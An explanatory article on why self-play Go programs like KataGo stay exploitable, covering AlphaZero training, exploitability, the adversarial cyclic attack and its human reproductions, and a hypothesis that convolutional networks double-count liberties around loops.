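# Why self-play game programs remain exploitable: network architecture, self-play training or the game itself

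## How self-play programs learn, and what makes one exploitable

In self-play, a game program learns from games between copies of itself. It needs the rules of the game but no human examples. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a self-play program that started from random play and within 24 hours reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and the board game Go. KataGo, for years the strongest publicly available Go program, learns in the same way. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced it as an improved AlphaZero that needs about a fiftieth of the computation of comparable programs.

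This kind of strength does not protect a program against every opponent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an agent solely to defeat KataGo. The agent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet it loses to amateurs. Its main strategy, the cyclic attack, leads KataGo to build a large loop of stones and then lose it. Human experts who copy this strategy beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Attempts to fix the weakness have only partly worked. In March 2026, KataGo's developer, David Wu, still called the problem unsolved at a fundamental level in the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*.

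Researchers disagree about why these programs are exploitable. The cause may be the type of neural network, self-play itself, the strategic structure of Go, or a general failure of learned networks to handle cases unlike their training data.

### Groups, liberties and eyes

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones never move once placed, but they can be captured. An empty point next to a stone along a line is a liberty of that stone. Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a connected group, which the British Go Association's *How to Play* calls a string. Diagonal contact does not connect stones. The stones in a group share their liberties, and when the opponent fills the last one, the whole group comes off the board.

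An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. A group with a single one-point eye can still die, because the opponent can fill all the outside liberties and then play in the eye, the group's last liberty. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe. The opponent would have to fill both eyes, one turn at a time, and the first stone placed in either eye would have no liberties while the group still had one in the other. Many rule sets forbid such a move. The rules that computer Go commonly uses, given by Tromp and Taylor in *The game of Go*, have no separate ban on self-capture, but they also prevent the move, because removing the stone would restore the previous board position and no move may repeat an earlier position.

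It can be hard to tell whether an enclosed point is a real eye. The stones around it may belong to groups that touch only diagonally, and if the opponent captures one of those groups, the point is no longer enclosed. Wu told Go Magic that, by the usual rule of thumb, an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four diagonal corners around it. The rule works for ordinary groups but fails for a group that forms a loop, because its parts are connected around the loop and the opponent cannot capture them separately.

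Two neighbouring groups that both lack two eyes often race to capture each other. In the simplest races, the number of liberties decides the outcome. If each side has four liberties, the side that moves first wins. If one side has five and the other has four, the side with five wins no matter who moves first. A player who miscounts the liberties of a large group can therefore lose the group, and usually the game.

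Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a game ends after two consecutive passes. Each player scores the points that their stones occupy plus the empty points that only their colour reaches. The rules ban repeating an earlier arrangement of stones, so every game ends.

### One turn of AlphaZero-style training

At the centre of the program sits a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, written θ. It takes a position s and produces two outputs:

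$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

The policy output **p** assigns a probability to every move. The value output v estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. In Go, AlphaZero's input records only the stones of each side over the last eight positions and the colour to move. It does not mark groups, liberties or eyes, so whatever the network computes about them comes from training. KataGo adds some hand-designed inputs.

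To choose a move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. Each pass follows moves down the tree, favouring those with a high probability from the network, good values so far and few earlier visits. When it reaches a new position, it averages the network's value for that position into the estimate for every move along the path. Search effort is measured in visits, the number of positions the search examines per move. AlphaZero used 800 passes per move in training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play at only 64 visits for a KataGo network from the end of 2023.

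Suppose the network gives three moves the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search then divides its 800 visits among them as 200, 560 and 40. The search distribution π is 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, so reading ahead has made the second move the most probable instead of the first. The program draws its move from π, then uses the same network to search for the other side's move. This repeats until the game ends with a result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.

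Every position from the game now carries two training targets, π for the policy output and z for the value output. Training adjusts θ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The middle term shrinks as **p** gets closer to π, so in the example it pushes the probability of 0.3 up towards 0.70. The last term keeps the parameters small. The updated network then plays the next games, and its better predictions improve the search, which in turn produces better targets. In AlphaZero the latest network always played both sides. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, used the best network so far and replaced it only when a newer one won 55% of the games between them. Silver and colleagues ran AlphaZero's loop for 21 million games of Go.

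Dean (2026) notes in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that an ideal value function would score a position by the chance of winning against the strongest possible opponent, but that there is no direct way to get data for this. AlphaGo, the 2016 forerunner of these programs, learned instead from the results of its own self-play, as AlphaZero and KataGo do. Because each program plays a copy of itself, both sides can share a mistake that training leaves uncorrected. If a group is in danger and neither copy attacks it, the group lives, its owner may well win, and the result supports the network's estimate that the group was safe. AlphaZero adds random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search so that the program tries moves the network rates low during training, but noise on single moves is less likely to produce a plan that takes dozens of coordinated moves.

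### How a network passes information across the board

A convolutional network (CNN) is a stack of layers in which the value at each point depends only on nearby points in the previous layer. With the usual three-by-three window, information moves one point per layer, so it needs 18 layers to cross a full-sized board. KataGo needs fewer because it adds steps that pool information from the whole board within a single layer.

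A transformer connects all points on the board at once. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues represent each point as a token, which is a list of numbers. An operation called attention then updates every token with a weighted mixture of all the others. A vision transformer (ViT) applies this method to images or boards, though some versions use patches of several points as tokens.

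Each design carries an inductive bias, a tendency to learn some rules more readily than others from the same data. Silver and colleagues argued that convolution suits Go because liberties depend on adjacent points and the rules are the same everywhere on the board. But the liberties of a long group may lie far apart, so a network has to combine information along the group's whole length to count them. Convolution was the standard choice for Go programs for a decade, but according to the Go analysis service AI Sensei, KataGo had by August 2026 released a transformer-based network that gives stronger analysis at about the same speed.

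### Best responses and exploitability

In game theory a policy is a complete rule for choosing moves. KataGo with a fixed network and a fixed search budget is one. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, let u(σ, π) be the average payoff of a player who uses policy σ against an opponent who uses π (here a policy, no longer the search distribution). The best response to π is the σ that makes this payoff largest. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing only their own. All equilibria of such a game give the same payoff, the value of the game, written V for the player who uses σ. The exploitability of π is what a best response earns beyond it:

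$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\sigma}\, u(\sigma, \pi) - V$$

Take rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and a value of 0, against an opponent who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each:

- Rock earns 0.50 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 = 0.
- Paper earns 0.50 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25.
- Scissors earns 0.50 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = −0.25.

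Paper is the best response, and the opponent's exploitability is 0.25. A player who chose each option a third of the time would have zero exploitability.

Go also has policies with zero exploitability. Players see the whole board and every game must end, so in principle one could work backwards from the final positions and find a perfect move everywhere. In practice, the game is too large. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10<sup>172</sup> possible states, and Dean puts the tree of possible games at roughly 10<sup>360</sup> nodes. Wu told Go Magic that, to his knowledge, the largest board with a full proof of best play is 5 by 5, or possibly 5 by 6. Finding the best response to KataGo is a narrower task than finding perfect play, since one can run KataGo to get its replies. But an exact answer would still have to cover every line of play an opponent could steer the game into,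 with a KataGo search at each turn.

Researchers therefore train an adversary against the fixed program, the victim, and measure how well it does. The best response does at least as well as any particular adversary, so the measured result is a lower bound on exploitability. In the rock-paper-scissors example, an adversary that had only learned to choose at random between rock and paper would score 0.125, half the true exploitability. In Go, if a win counts as +1, a loss counts as −1 and colours are assigned at random, the value of the game is 0 by symmetry. An adversary that wins 97% of its games then scores 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94, so the victim's exploitability is between 0.94 and the maximum of 1.

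A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. An adversary that loses every game may have trained for too short a time or started in the wrong place, and another might succeed. This matters most when testing a repaired program. If the program beats the old adversary, it has only withstood a fixed attack. An adaptive attack, in which the adversary trains again against the repaired program, is a harder test.

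A high win rate against KataGo does not by itself distinguish exploitation from better play, because a perfect Go player would beat KataGo too. Wang and colleagues therefore reported that their attack took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and they checked that amateurs far weaker than KataGo could beat the adversary. Such an agent follows an adversarial policy, meaning that it plays legal moves and wins by provoking errors in a particular victim. They also acknowledged that any Go program must have weaknesses, since perfect play is out of reach. A weakness needs explaining when it takes little computation to find, is simple enough for a person to use and is hard to remove.

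Certain idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which gave some reason to expect self-play programs to be less exploitable. In fictitious play, the oldest of these forms, each player repeatedly adopts a best response to the average of the opponent's past play. AlphaZero-style training differs in several ways. The opponent is the latest network, not an average over past ones. Each update is a modest improvement that falls well short of a best response. The network also has to generalise from millions of games to more positions than any amount of play could cover. The proofs therefore do not apply to KataGo, but they do not show which of these differences makes it exploitable.

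### Five candidate causes

The question of whether architecture or training makes a program exploitable combines at least five factors that an experiment can change: the network, the positions it trains on, the opponents it trains against, the game, and the search. If an experiment changes one factor and the exploit remains, the failure does not require that factor's original form. The original form may still contribute, since other factors could produce the same failure without it.

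The network's architecture matters because the training games don't determine how it will judge positions outside them. According to Wu, cyclic groups are very rare in KataGo's training, and the network extrapolates to them incorrectly from the behaviour of ordinary groups. Another architecture could extrapolate differently from the same games. A fair test would be to train a different type of network by the same self-play procedure, then train a new adversary against it. If the new program resists attack but a convolutional program of similar strength does not, that is evidence that convolution contributes to the vulnerability. If the same kind of attack beats both, convolution is not a necessary cause, but the two types of network may still share a weakness that is.

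One possible explanation is that cyclic groups are too rare in the training positions, and that almost any network would judge them correctly if it trained on enough of them. An experimenter can test this by adding such positions and changing nothing else. Tseng and colleagues report that since December 2022 KataGo has started some of its self-play training games from hand-written positions based on the attack, at first about 0.08% of games and later a few tenths of a percent. KataGo still plays against itself in those games. If the network could then defend against new variants of the attack, rarity would have been the main problem. If it could defend only against the variants in its training set, that would suggest the problem lies in how the network generalises.

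The effect of the choice of opponents is harder to isolate, because a new opponent also brings new positions. Tseng and colleagues also trained a KataGo victim that played 18% of its games against a frozen adversary and the rest against itself. An improvement from such training could come from the opponent's different habits or merely from the positions it creates. Separating the two requires a control trained by ordinary self-play from the same positions, with the same network and the same amount of training. Only an improvement beyond the control's could be attributed to the opponent itself.

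The game-based explanation is that Go has so many strategies that beat some opponents and lose to others that a program improving against itself fails to learn how to counter them all. This would not make every policy exploitable, because perfect play exists. The explanation would gain support if the same training method and kind of network produced programs whose exploitability varied with the structure of the game. If a program learned Go by another method with a practical amount of compute and then withstood serious adaptive attacks, that would show that Go's structure alone does not produce the weakness.

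Search can affect exploitability during both play and training. To test its effect during play, researchers can keep the network fixed, raise the number of visits and see whether the adversary's win rate falls. If the exploit disappears at a moderate budget, the problem was too little search, but if it survives at very large budgets, the network's evaluations are misleading the search. Silver and colleagues expected errors in these evaluations to cancel out when the search averages over many positions. That works for errors that vary from one position to the next, but if the network evaluates a doomed group as safe in nearly every position the search reaches, the average is wrong as well. During training, search also produces the policy targets, so the network doesn't learn a refutation that search misses at 800 visits. To test this, researchers would train programs with different search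 budgets and then attack them all at the same number of visits.

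## The cyclic attack on Go programs

Any explanation of why Go programs are exploitable has to fit the results that Wang and colleagues obtained in 2022 and 2023. They attacked the strongest KataGo network of the time, which had 40 blocks of convolutional layers. They estimated that training it had taken the equivalent of at least 15,881 days on a single Nvidia V100 GPU. KataGo's training has since included positions from the attack, so the win rates from these experiments apply to the 2022 network, not the current program.

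### Training an adversary against a frozen victim

The adversary learned in almost the same way as KataGo, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of a copy of itself. Wang and colleagues call this victim-play. They trained the adversary only on positions where it was the adversary's turn, so that it would learn to beat KataGo's moves rather than imitate them.

The search had to change as well. In self-play, a program can use its own network to predict the opponent's replies, but an adversary that did this would plan against an opponent that plays like itself. Wang and colleagues therefore used two networks in one search. At the adversary's turns in the search tree, moves were chosen in the usual way. At the victim's turns, the search drew a reply from the move probabilities of KataGo's network. This takes little computation, but it makes the simulated KataGo weaker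 than the real one, which searches before it moves. They also built a version that runs a complete KataGo search at every simulated victim turn. This version predicts the replies much better but multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits, so they used it only for selected tests.

This method needs KataGo's outputs for any position but not its parameters, and anyone who can run a copy of the program can get those outputs. The adversary's network started from random parameters and had only 6 blocks. Wang and colleagues expected the random start to favour searching for weaknesses over learning ordinary strong play.

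A random network loses practically every game against a strong KataGo, so it struggles to learn how to win. The researchers therefore trained the adversary on a curriculum of increasingly strong victims. KataGo's developers publish saved networks from throughout its training, and the adversary first played a small, early one that used no search. Once it won more than half its games, it moved on to a later network. When it reached the strongest network, the researchers gradually increased that network's search from 2 visits per move to 4, then 8, and eventually 131,072. For most of these steps, the adversary had to win 75% of its games to advance. It also learned something from the games it lost, because KataGo's training method includes extra targets, such as which side ends up owning each point.

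### From the pass attack to the cyclic attack

The first adversary exploited the way KataGo ends games. It secured one corner and left some stones in the large area that KataGo controlled. Human players would agree that those stones were dead and remove them. The Tromp-Taylor rules have no such step, so the stones stayed and KataGo scored nothing for the empty points around them. KataGo passed anyway, the adversary also passed, and the game ended with the adversary ahead.

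This pass attack took 20.4 GPU-days to train, or 0.13% of KataGo's training compute, and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network always put its chances of winning above 99.5% after its last move, but it won only three. KataGo wasn't following human scoring customs, since it had trained on these rules and the researchers had switched off its optional settings for human-style play. They suspect that the games were too different from those in its self-play training. The adversary's network estimated its chances at 98.6%, close to its actual win rate of 98.8%. A convolutional network can therefore judge these positions correctly once it has trained on them, though this doesn't show that the same is true of loops.

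The pass attack was also easy to stop. The adversary's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used 8 visits per move, and the attack stopped working at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule that stops KataGo from passing until a pass can no longer change the result. KataGo remained about as strong, and the adversary lost all 1,600 evaluation games.

The researchers then trained a new adversary from scratch against KataGo with this rule in place. At about 220 million training steps, it was beating KataGo without search by getting it to build a large group with few liberties, surrounded by many small threats. Most of these groups did not form loops, and the method won almost no games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps, the adversary relied mainly on loops, but it did not win consistently against deeper search until nearly 500 million. KataGo without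 search therefore misjudges several kinds of large group, and the adversary eventually learned to exploit the looped kind against search as well.

Training the final cyclic adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary played fewer than 2% as many training games as KataGo had, but its games took a lot of compute because KataGo searched so deeply in the later stages of the adversary's training. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, already won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

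### How one game goes

*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, summarises the cyclic attack in two steps. The adversary forms a group that the victim surrounds, and then the adversary surrounds the victim's encircling stones. Wang and colleagues analyse a typical game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move and the adversary played White.

White's opening moves were poor by normal standards, and KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. A strong human player in KataGo's position would also have had a large advantage. At move 20, White began building a square group of four stones in one quarter of the board. By ordinary judgment this group was dead. Elsewhere, White played mostly on the second and third lines from the edge and let KataGo dominate the centre. The researchers suspect that this dominance later led KataGo to leave many of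 White's moves there unanswered.

From move 74, White began to use the "dead" stones to help surround Black's stones in the top left, which had connected into a loop. This took more than 100 moves. Until White's move 189, KataGo could still have saved the loop and won by a huge margin. The saving moves were straightforward, and the researchers think someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found them, but KataGo played elsewhere. After move 189 the loop could not escape, and Black had no way to recover, though the game continued for another 109 moves.

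When KataGo loses this way, it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then drops sharply, often just one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates for the same games change much more slowly and are less confident.

Wang and colleagues also examined ten games that the adversary lost. In every one, KataGo had formed a loop or a loop with one stone missing. In four, the adversary could have captured the loop but let it escape, in some cases because KataGo did not defend in the adversary's search simulations. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement. It may have detected the danger, but most of its moves were also ordinary ways to finish a game from far ahead. A KataGo win is therefore weak evidence that it judged the loop correctly.

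The size of the loop matters. The adversary formed loops and won only on boards of at least 12 by 12. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* argues that small loops, such as a ring of stones around a one-point eye, should cause no trouble because they are extremely common in training games and a few layers are enough to recognise them. When the loop is large, its shape itself affects KataGo's evaluations. Wang and colleagues found that breaking the loop by changing a single stone dramatically changed the evaluations of many KataGo networks, even though it did not affect who was winning.

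### Why more search helps only partly

Against KataGo without the passing rule, the adversary's win rate fell as the search budget rose:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the gap between 82% and 72% could be chance, but the fall from 97.3% is too large for that. Even with ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo lost most games.

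Search helps less than one might expect because it depends on the network it is supposed to correct. At each step down the tree, KataGo's search follows the move c with the highest score:

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\, p(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(c)}$$

Here V̄(c) is the average value of the positions the search has examined after move c, from the point of view of the player to move. The network's probability for the move is p(c), n(c) is the number of visits to c, N is the total number of visits to all moves in the position, and α sets how much the search explores. Until the search reaches the end of a game, both V̄ and p come from the network. A network that rates a doomed loop as safe therefore distorts V̄, and it may also give too low a probability to the opponent's moves that would capture the loop.

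Suppose the opponent needs four correct moves to capture the loop, and the network gives each of them a probability of 10%. While all moves look equally good, the search divides its visits roughly in proportion to these probabilities. Even if it always picked the right defensive replies in between, only about one visit in 10,000 would follow the attack to the end. A search of 1,600 visits would probably miss the capture, while a search of 10 million would reach it about 1,000 times. Once the stones are off the board, the network can evaluate the position as lost, and the search can send more visits down that line. But if the network gave each attacking move a probability of 1%, even a billion visits would reach the capture only about ten times.

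The preceding numbers are made up, but Wang and colleagues' tests fit the same pattern. They took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits, found the last position in each from which it could still have won, and ran longer searches from there. KataGo ranked a winning move first in two of the ten positions at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000, seven at 250,000 and eight at 500,000.

The adversary in those ten games was an earlier version that had never trained against more than 256 visits. After training against deeper search, the final version set longer traps. In 25 wins by each version against KataGo at 10 million visits, the average number of moves between KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture and the capture itself rose from 6.4 for the earlier version to 8.4 for the final one. KataGo still chose a losing move every time when it was given a billion visits in each of five positions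 from games it had lost with a million visits per move.

The adversary's lower win rates at high search budgets may overstate how much search protects KataGo. The adversary's search always simulated a KataGo that plays without searching, a simulation that becomes less accurate as KataGo searches more. When the researchers gave an earlier version of the adversary an exact simulation of KataGo's search, it won all its games at the budgets they tested. They lacked the compute to do the same at very high budgets. Deeper search may also lead KataGo to choose moves that create fewer loops, without making it any better at judging loops.

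More search during play therefore reduces the weakness, but no practical amount of search removes it. These experiments do not show whether more search during training would help, because they used the same KataGo network throughout.

### Other programs and human players

Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary against two other strong Go programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without retraining it. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero at up to 40,000 visits per move and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo at 80,000. These rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs, and even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

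The low rates do not show that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo judge loops better than KataGo. The adversary's search still simulated KataGo, so it kept predicting replies that the other two programs did not play. A program can misjudge the same loop and still spoil the attack by choosing different moves. Wang and colleagues saw something like this with a very early KataGo network. As the adversary trained further, it beat that network less often, although the network was much weaker than later KataGo networks. From the games, they concluded that the early network probably had not detected the trap. It played many unnecessary defensive moves, and some of them happened to save its groups.

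Human players are better evidence, because they can adapt to each program. Kellin Pelrine, one of Wang's co-authors, learned the attack from the adversary's game records and then played without a computer's help. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* describes him as a strong amateur. He first built an inside group for the program to surround, then loosely surrounded the program's loop, and secured the capture before the program defended. While doing this, he had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

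Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest bot available on the KGS Go server. According to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, he also captured the loop in the fifteenth game, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He then gave the same bot successive handicaps of three, five and nine extra stones, placed on the board before play began, and won each time. A human professional given nine stones would win practically every game against any opponent. Pelrine also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and he won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. Other people have since used the attack to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

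The attack therefore does not depend on a quirk of one set of trained parameters, or on the features that distinguish KataGo from Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, such as its hand-designed inputs and its pooling of information from the whole board. It also does not depend on a particular sequence of moves, since Pelrine could reproduce it against programs that play differently.

The weakness shared by KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo does not show whether convolution or self-play is responsible, because all three programs use convolutional networks and AlphaZero-style training. The comparison also cannot rule out the structure of Go or a lack of training examples, because the programs play the same game and large loops are very rare in ordinary play. Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the error in the network's internal activations, but only in KataGo.

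### Two kinds of human win in 2026

In an August 2026 livestream, Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion who lost 0–3 to AlphaGo in 2017, said that players can now beat the strongest Go programs by pretending to be bad at the game. According to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he explained that researchers first beat strong programs with very weak ones, and that people then found they could do the same with messy, confusing moves. He said this works even when the program gets nine extra stones.

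Ke did not describe loops in the remarks that 三言财经 reported, but the weak adversary and the nine stones he mentioned match the cyclic attack. He made the attack sound easier than it is, because strange moves alone are not enough. Wang and colleagues tested four simple strategies against KataGo: random moves, random moves along the edge, a spiral, and mirroring KataGo's moves. With the passing rule in place, KataGo lost almost no games to any of them, even without search. Ke also said that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the weakness in 2017. That is plausible, since AlphaGo also combined convolutional networks with self-play, but outsiders cannot check because DeepMind never released the program.

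KataGo's loss to Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, in July 2026 was a different kind of defeat from its losses to the cyclic attack. Shin won the three-game match 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favour. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts that head start at about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute while Shin was thinking. It ran on four consumer graphics cards, according to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026).

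KataGo won the first game. Shin said an early move had completely surprised him and ruined his preparation, and KataGo later punished his slight mistake at move 90. In the second game, Shin chose a long standard opening that settles much of the board, which left KataGo less room to catch up, and he won by 4.5 points. In the third, he again avoided fights and secured territory, and he won by 11.5 points, as 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reported.

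Shin's lead shrank in both of his wins, from about 17 points to 4.5 in the second game and from 18.5 to 11.5 in the third. KataGo outplayed him, but not by enough to overcome the handicap. The match reports describe careful defence of a lead, with no sign that he had provoked a gross misjudgment. Pelrine, by contrast, gave the program up to nine stones, and his wins depended on capturing a group that it had failed to defend.

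David Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Shin's match fits the first description, since even the world's best player needed a head start. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* missed this difference when it called Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, although Pelrine had done so by 2023 without a handicap. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, claimed more narrowly that Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game.

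## The case that the network architecture is to blame

KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all use convolutional networks, and the cyclic attack works on all three. Tseng and colleagues thought a shared property, such as the type of network, was a more likely cause than a separate flaw in each program. A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, an article on the forum LessWrong, suspected "convolution blindness". On this view, training against one version of the attack only moves the weakness elsewhere.

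Wu suggested in early 2023 that convolutional networks learn a way of judging groups that works for almost every group but fails when a group forms a large loop. He made the suggestion in the LessWrong discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, and had already sketched it under the username lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, a forum thread that opened in November 2022.

### Counting liberties with local messages

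Wu compares a convolutional network to the game of telephone, because it passes information from point to point much as people whisper a message down a line. Each layer also has its own parameters, so training has to fit dozens of separate steps. Wu thinks it would be natural for training to settle on a method in which every layer does much the same simple thing, passing partial liberty counts along connected stones and adding to them on the way.

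In his example, a stone has one liberty directly to its north. It receives a count of 3 from its eastern neighbour, so it passes 4 to the west. It receives a count of 1 from the west, so it passes 2 to the east. It passes nothing to the south, where the opponent has a stone.

The same method can be written as a formula. Suppose stone i touches ℓ<sub>i</sub> empty points, and no empty point touches two stones of the group. The count that passes from stone i to a neighbouring stone j is

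$$m_{i\to j} = \ell_i + \sum_{k \neq j} m_{k\to i}$$

where k runs over the other stones of the group next to i. The sum leaves out j so that a count does not go straight back where it came from. To get the group's total, stone i adds its own liberties to the counts arriving from all its neighbours.

In a straight line of six stones with one liberty each, the third stone counts 1 liberty of its own, 2 from the left and 3 from the right, for a total of 6. Every other stone also gets 6, and further layers change nothing once the counts from both ends have arrived. The method also works for any group that branches like a tree, because there is only one path between any two stones, so each liberty reaches each stone exactly once.

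### A second lap around the loop

Now take a loop in which six stones, A to F, touch one empty point each and the stones between them touch none. The correct total is 6. A count that starts at A and moves clockwise grows like this:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lap | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Second lap | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |

After one lap the count is right, but it then continues from F to A, because the formula only prevents a count from turning straight back. It adds the same six liberties again and reaches 12 by the end of the second lap. The counts that travel anticlockwise also include these liberties, so the combined total is already too high once the counts in both directions have gone a little more than halfway round.

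Go networks are deep enough to count a loop's liberties more than once. Leela Zero's largest network has 40 blocks with two convolutional layers each, so a count could travel up to 80 points, or nearly three times around a loop of 28 stones along the edge of an eight-by-eight square. The error would also make the network overestimate the loop's safety, which the attack requires. A loop with six liberties loses a race against a group with nine, but a network that counted twelve would predict that the loop wins.

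Wu explains that to avoid the error, each message would also need to record where its liberties came from or which parts of the loop it had already covered. For example, a message could carry a list of liberties instead of a number. When the list "A, B, C, D, E, F" came back to A, A's liberty would already be on it, and the total would stay at 6. But the network would then have to keep track of many separate liberties through dozens of layers, instead of just a running total. Wu expects this to use more of the network's capacity and to be harder to learn.

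Large loops that are not already safe for some other reason are rare in ordinary games, so training does little to push the network beyond the simple method. Even when such loops occur, lightvector points out, that method often gives the right answer by luck. A loop can turn eyes that look false into real ones, so a group whose eyes or liberties the network has overcounted may well live anyway.

One or two layers of the network can recognise a small loop directly, without passing a count around it. A solid two-by-two block of stones contains such a loop, and a ring of eight stones around a one-point eye fits inside a single three-by-three window. The network also has to recognise small loops to tell whether a group has two eyes.

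KataGo's network pools information from the whole board, which lets distant parts of the board influence each other quickly. This does not obviously solve the problem, because a summary of the whole board does not record which liberties belong to which group or which ones have already been counted.

### Breaking the loop and changing nothing else

Another participant in the LessWrong discussion doubted that loops could fully explain the failures, because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has interior liberties. Wu replied that this supports his view that the loop is what matters, because KataGo handles interior liberties well when there is no large loop and fails consistently when there is one.

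He supported this with edited positions. In his case A, one group forms a closed loop around an enemy group, and KataGo misjudges the position. In cases B and C, a group still surrounds the enemy stones but does not connect back to itself, and KataGo judges the position correctly. A crosscut, a two-by-two square in which each colour holds one diagonal, can break the loop this way. Because stones do not connect diagonally, the crosscut separates the ends of the loop but still cuts the inner group off from its allies outside. The results were the same whether the surrounding group's liberties were mostly on the outside or shared with the inner group.

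Wang and colleagues made similar pairs of positions and gave them to KataGo's network without search:

| Source of the position | Difference within the pair | State of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | Two adjacent stones swap colours | Complete or broken; the group is dead |
| Human game against KataGo | One stone changes colour | Complete or broken; the group is dead |
| Based on an adversary's game | One stone moves by one point | Complete or incomplete; the group is alive |
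| Control, based on the same adversary's game | One stone moves | Broken in both |

In the first three pairs of boards, the change didn't affect any group's safety or liberty count, or the best next moves, and it moved the score by at most one point. Many KataGo networks still evaluated the two boards very differently in the hand-built pair and the pair from the human game.

These edits are the best evidence for Wu's hypothesis because they change the loop and almost nothing else. They rule out that KataGo fails merely because the group is large, the enemy stones are surrounded or the opponent opened the game strangely. They do not show that the network counts anything twice, because breaking the ring would also correct its judgment if it had simply learned that large ring-shaped groups are usually safe. They also do not show that convolution is responsible, since Wu and Wang's team tested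 only convolutional networks.

Wang and colleagues found that KataGo can also misjudge a loop with one stone missing. The simplest version of the hypothesis doesn't easily explain this, because a count passed only between connected stones would stop at the gap. The network may treat stones that could easily connect as already connected, as human players often do, but its method would then be less strict than the one in Wu's example.

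An experimenter could distinguish double-counting from shape recognition by keeping the loop the same and changing its liberties one at a time. If the network counts liberties more than once, each new liberty should change its evaluation more on a loop than on an ordinary group. Wu has created positions of roughly this kind, in which the same group has different numbers of liberties or of eyes that only look false, but he used them to train KataGo, not to measure how its errors change.

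### The same error in separately trained programs

Wu also gave test positions to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent reproduction of AlphaZero. He checked their move probabilities and value estimates and found that all three misjudged loops as badly as KataGo. Writing as lightvector, he said he had seen the problem in ELF and Leela Zero a couple of years before the adversary existed. They had trouble with positions such as the two-headed dragon, a group whose two eyes look false but keep it alive because its stones connect around a loop.

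These tests are more informative than the adversary's few wins against Leela Zero and ELF, because they don't depend on whether a program's style of play leads it into the trap. Four separately trained networks would be unlikely to share such a specific error by accident. But all four, including MiniGo, combine convolution with self-play, so comparing them doesn't show which of the two causes the error. Wu concluded that the error is general to AlphaZero-style programs with convolutional networks.

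### Looking for the error inside KataGo

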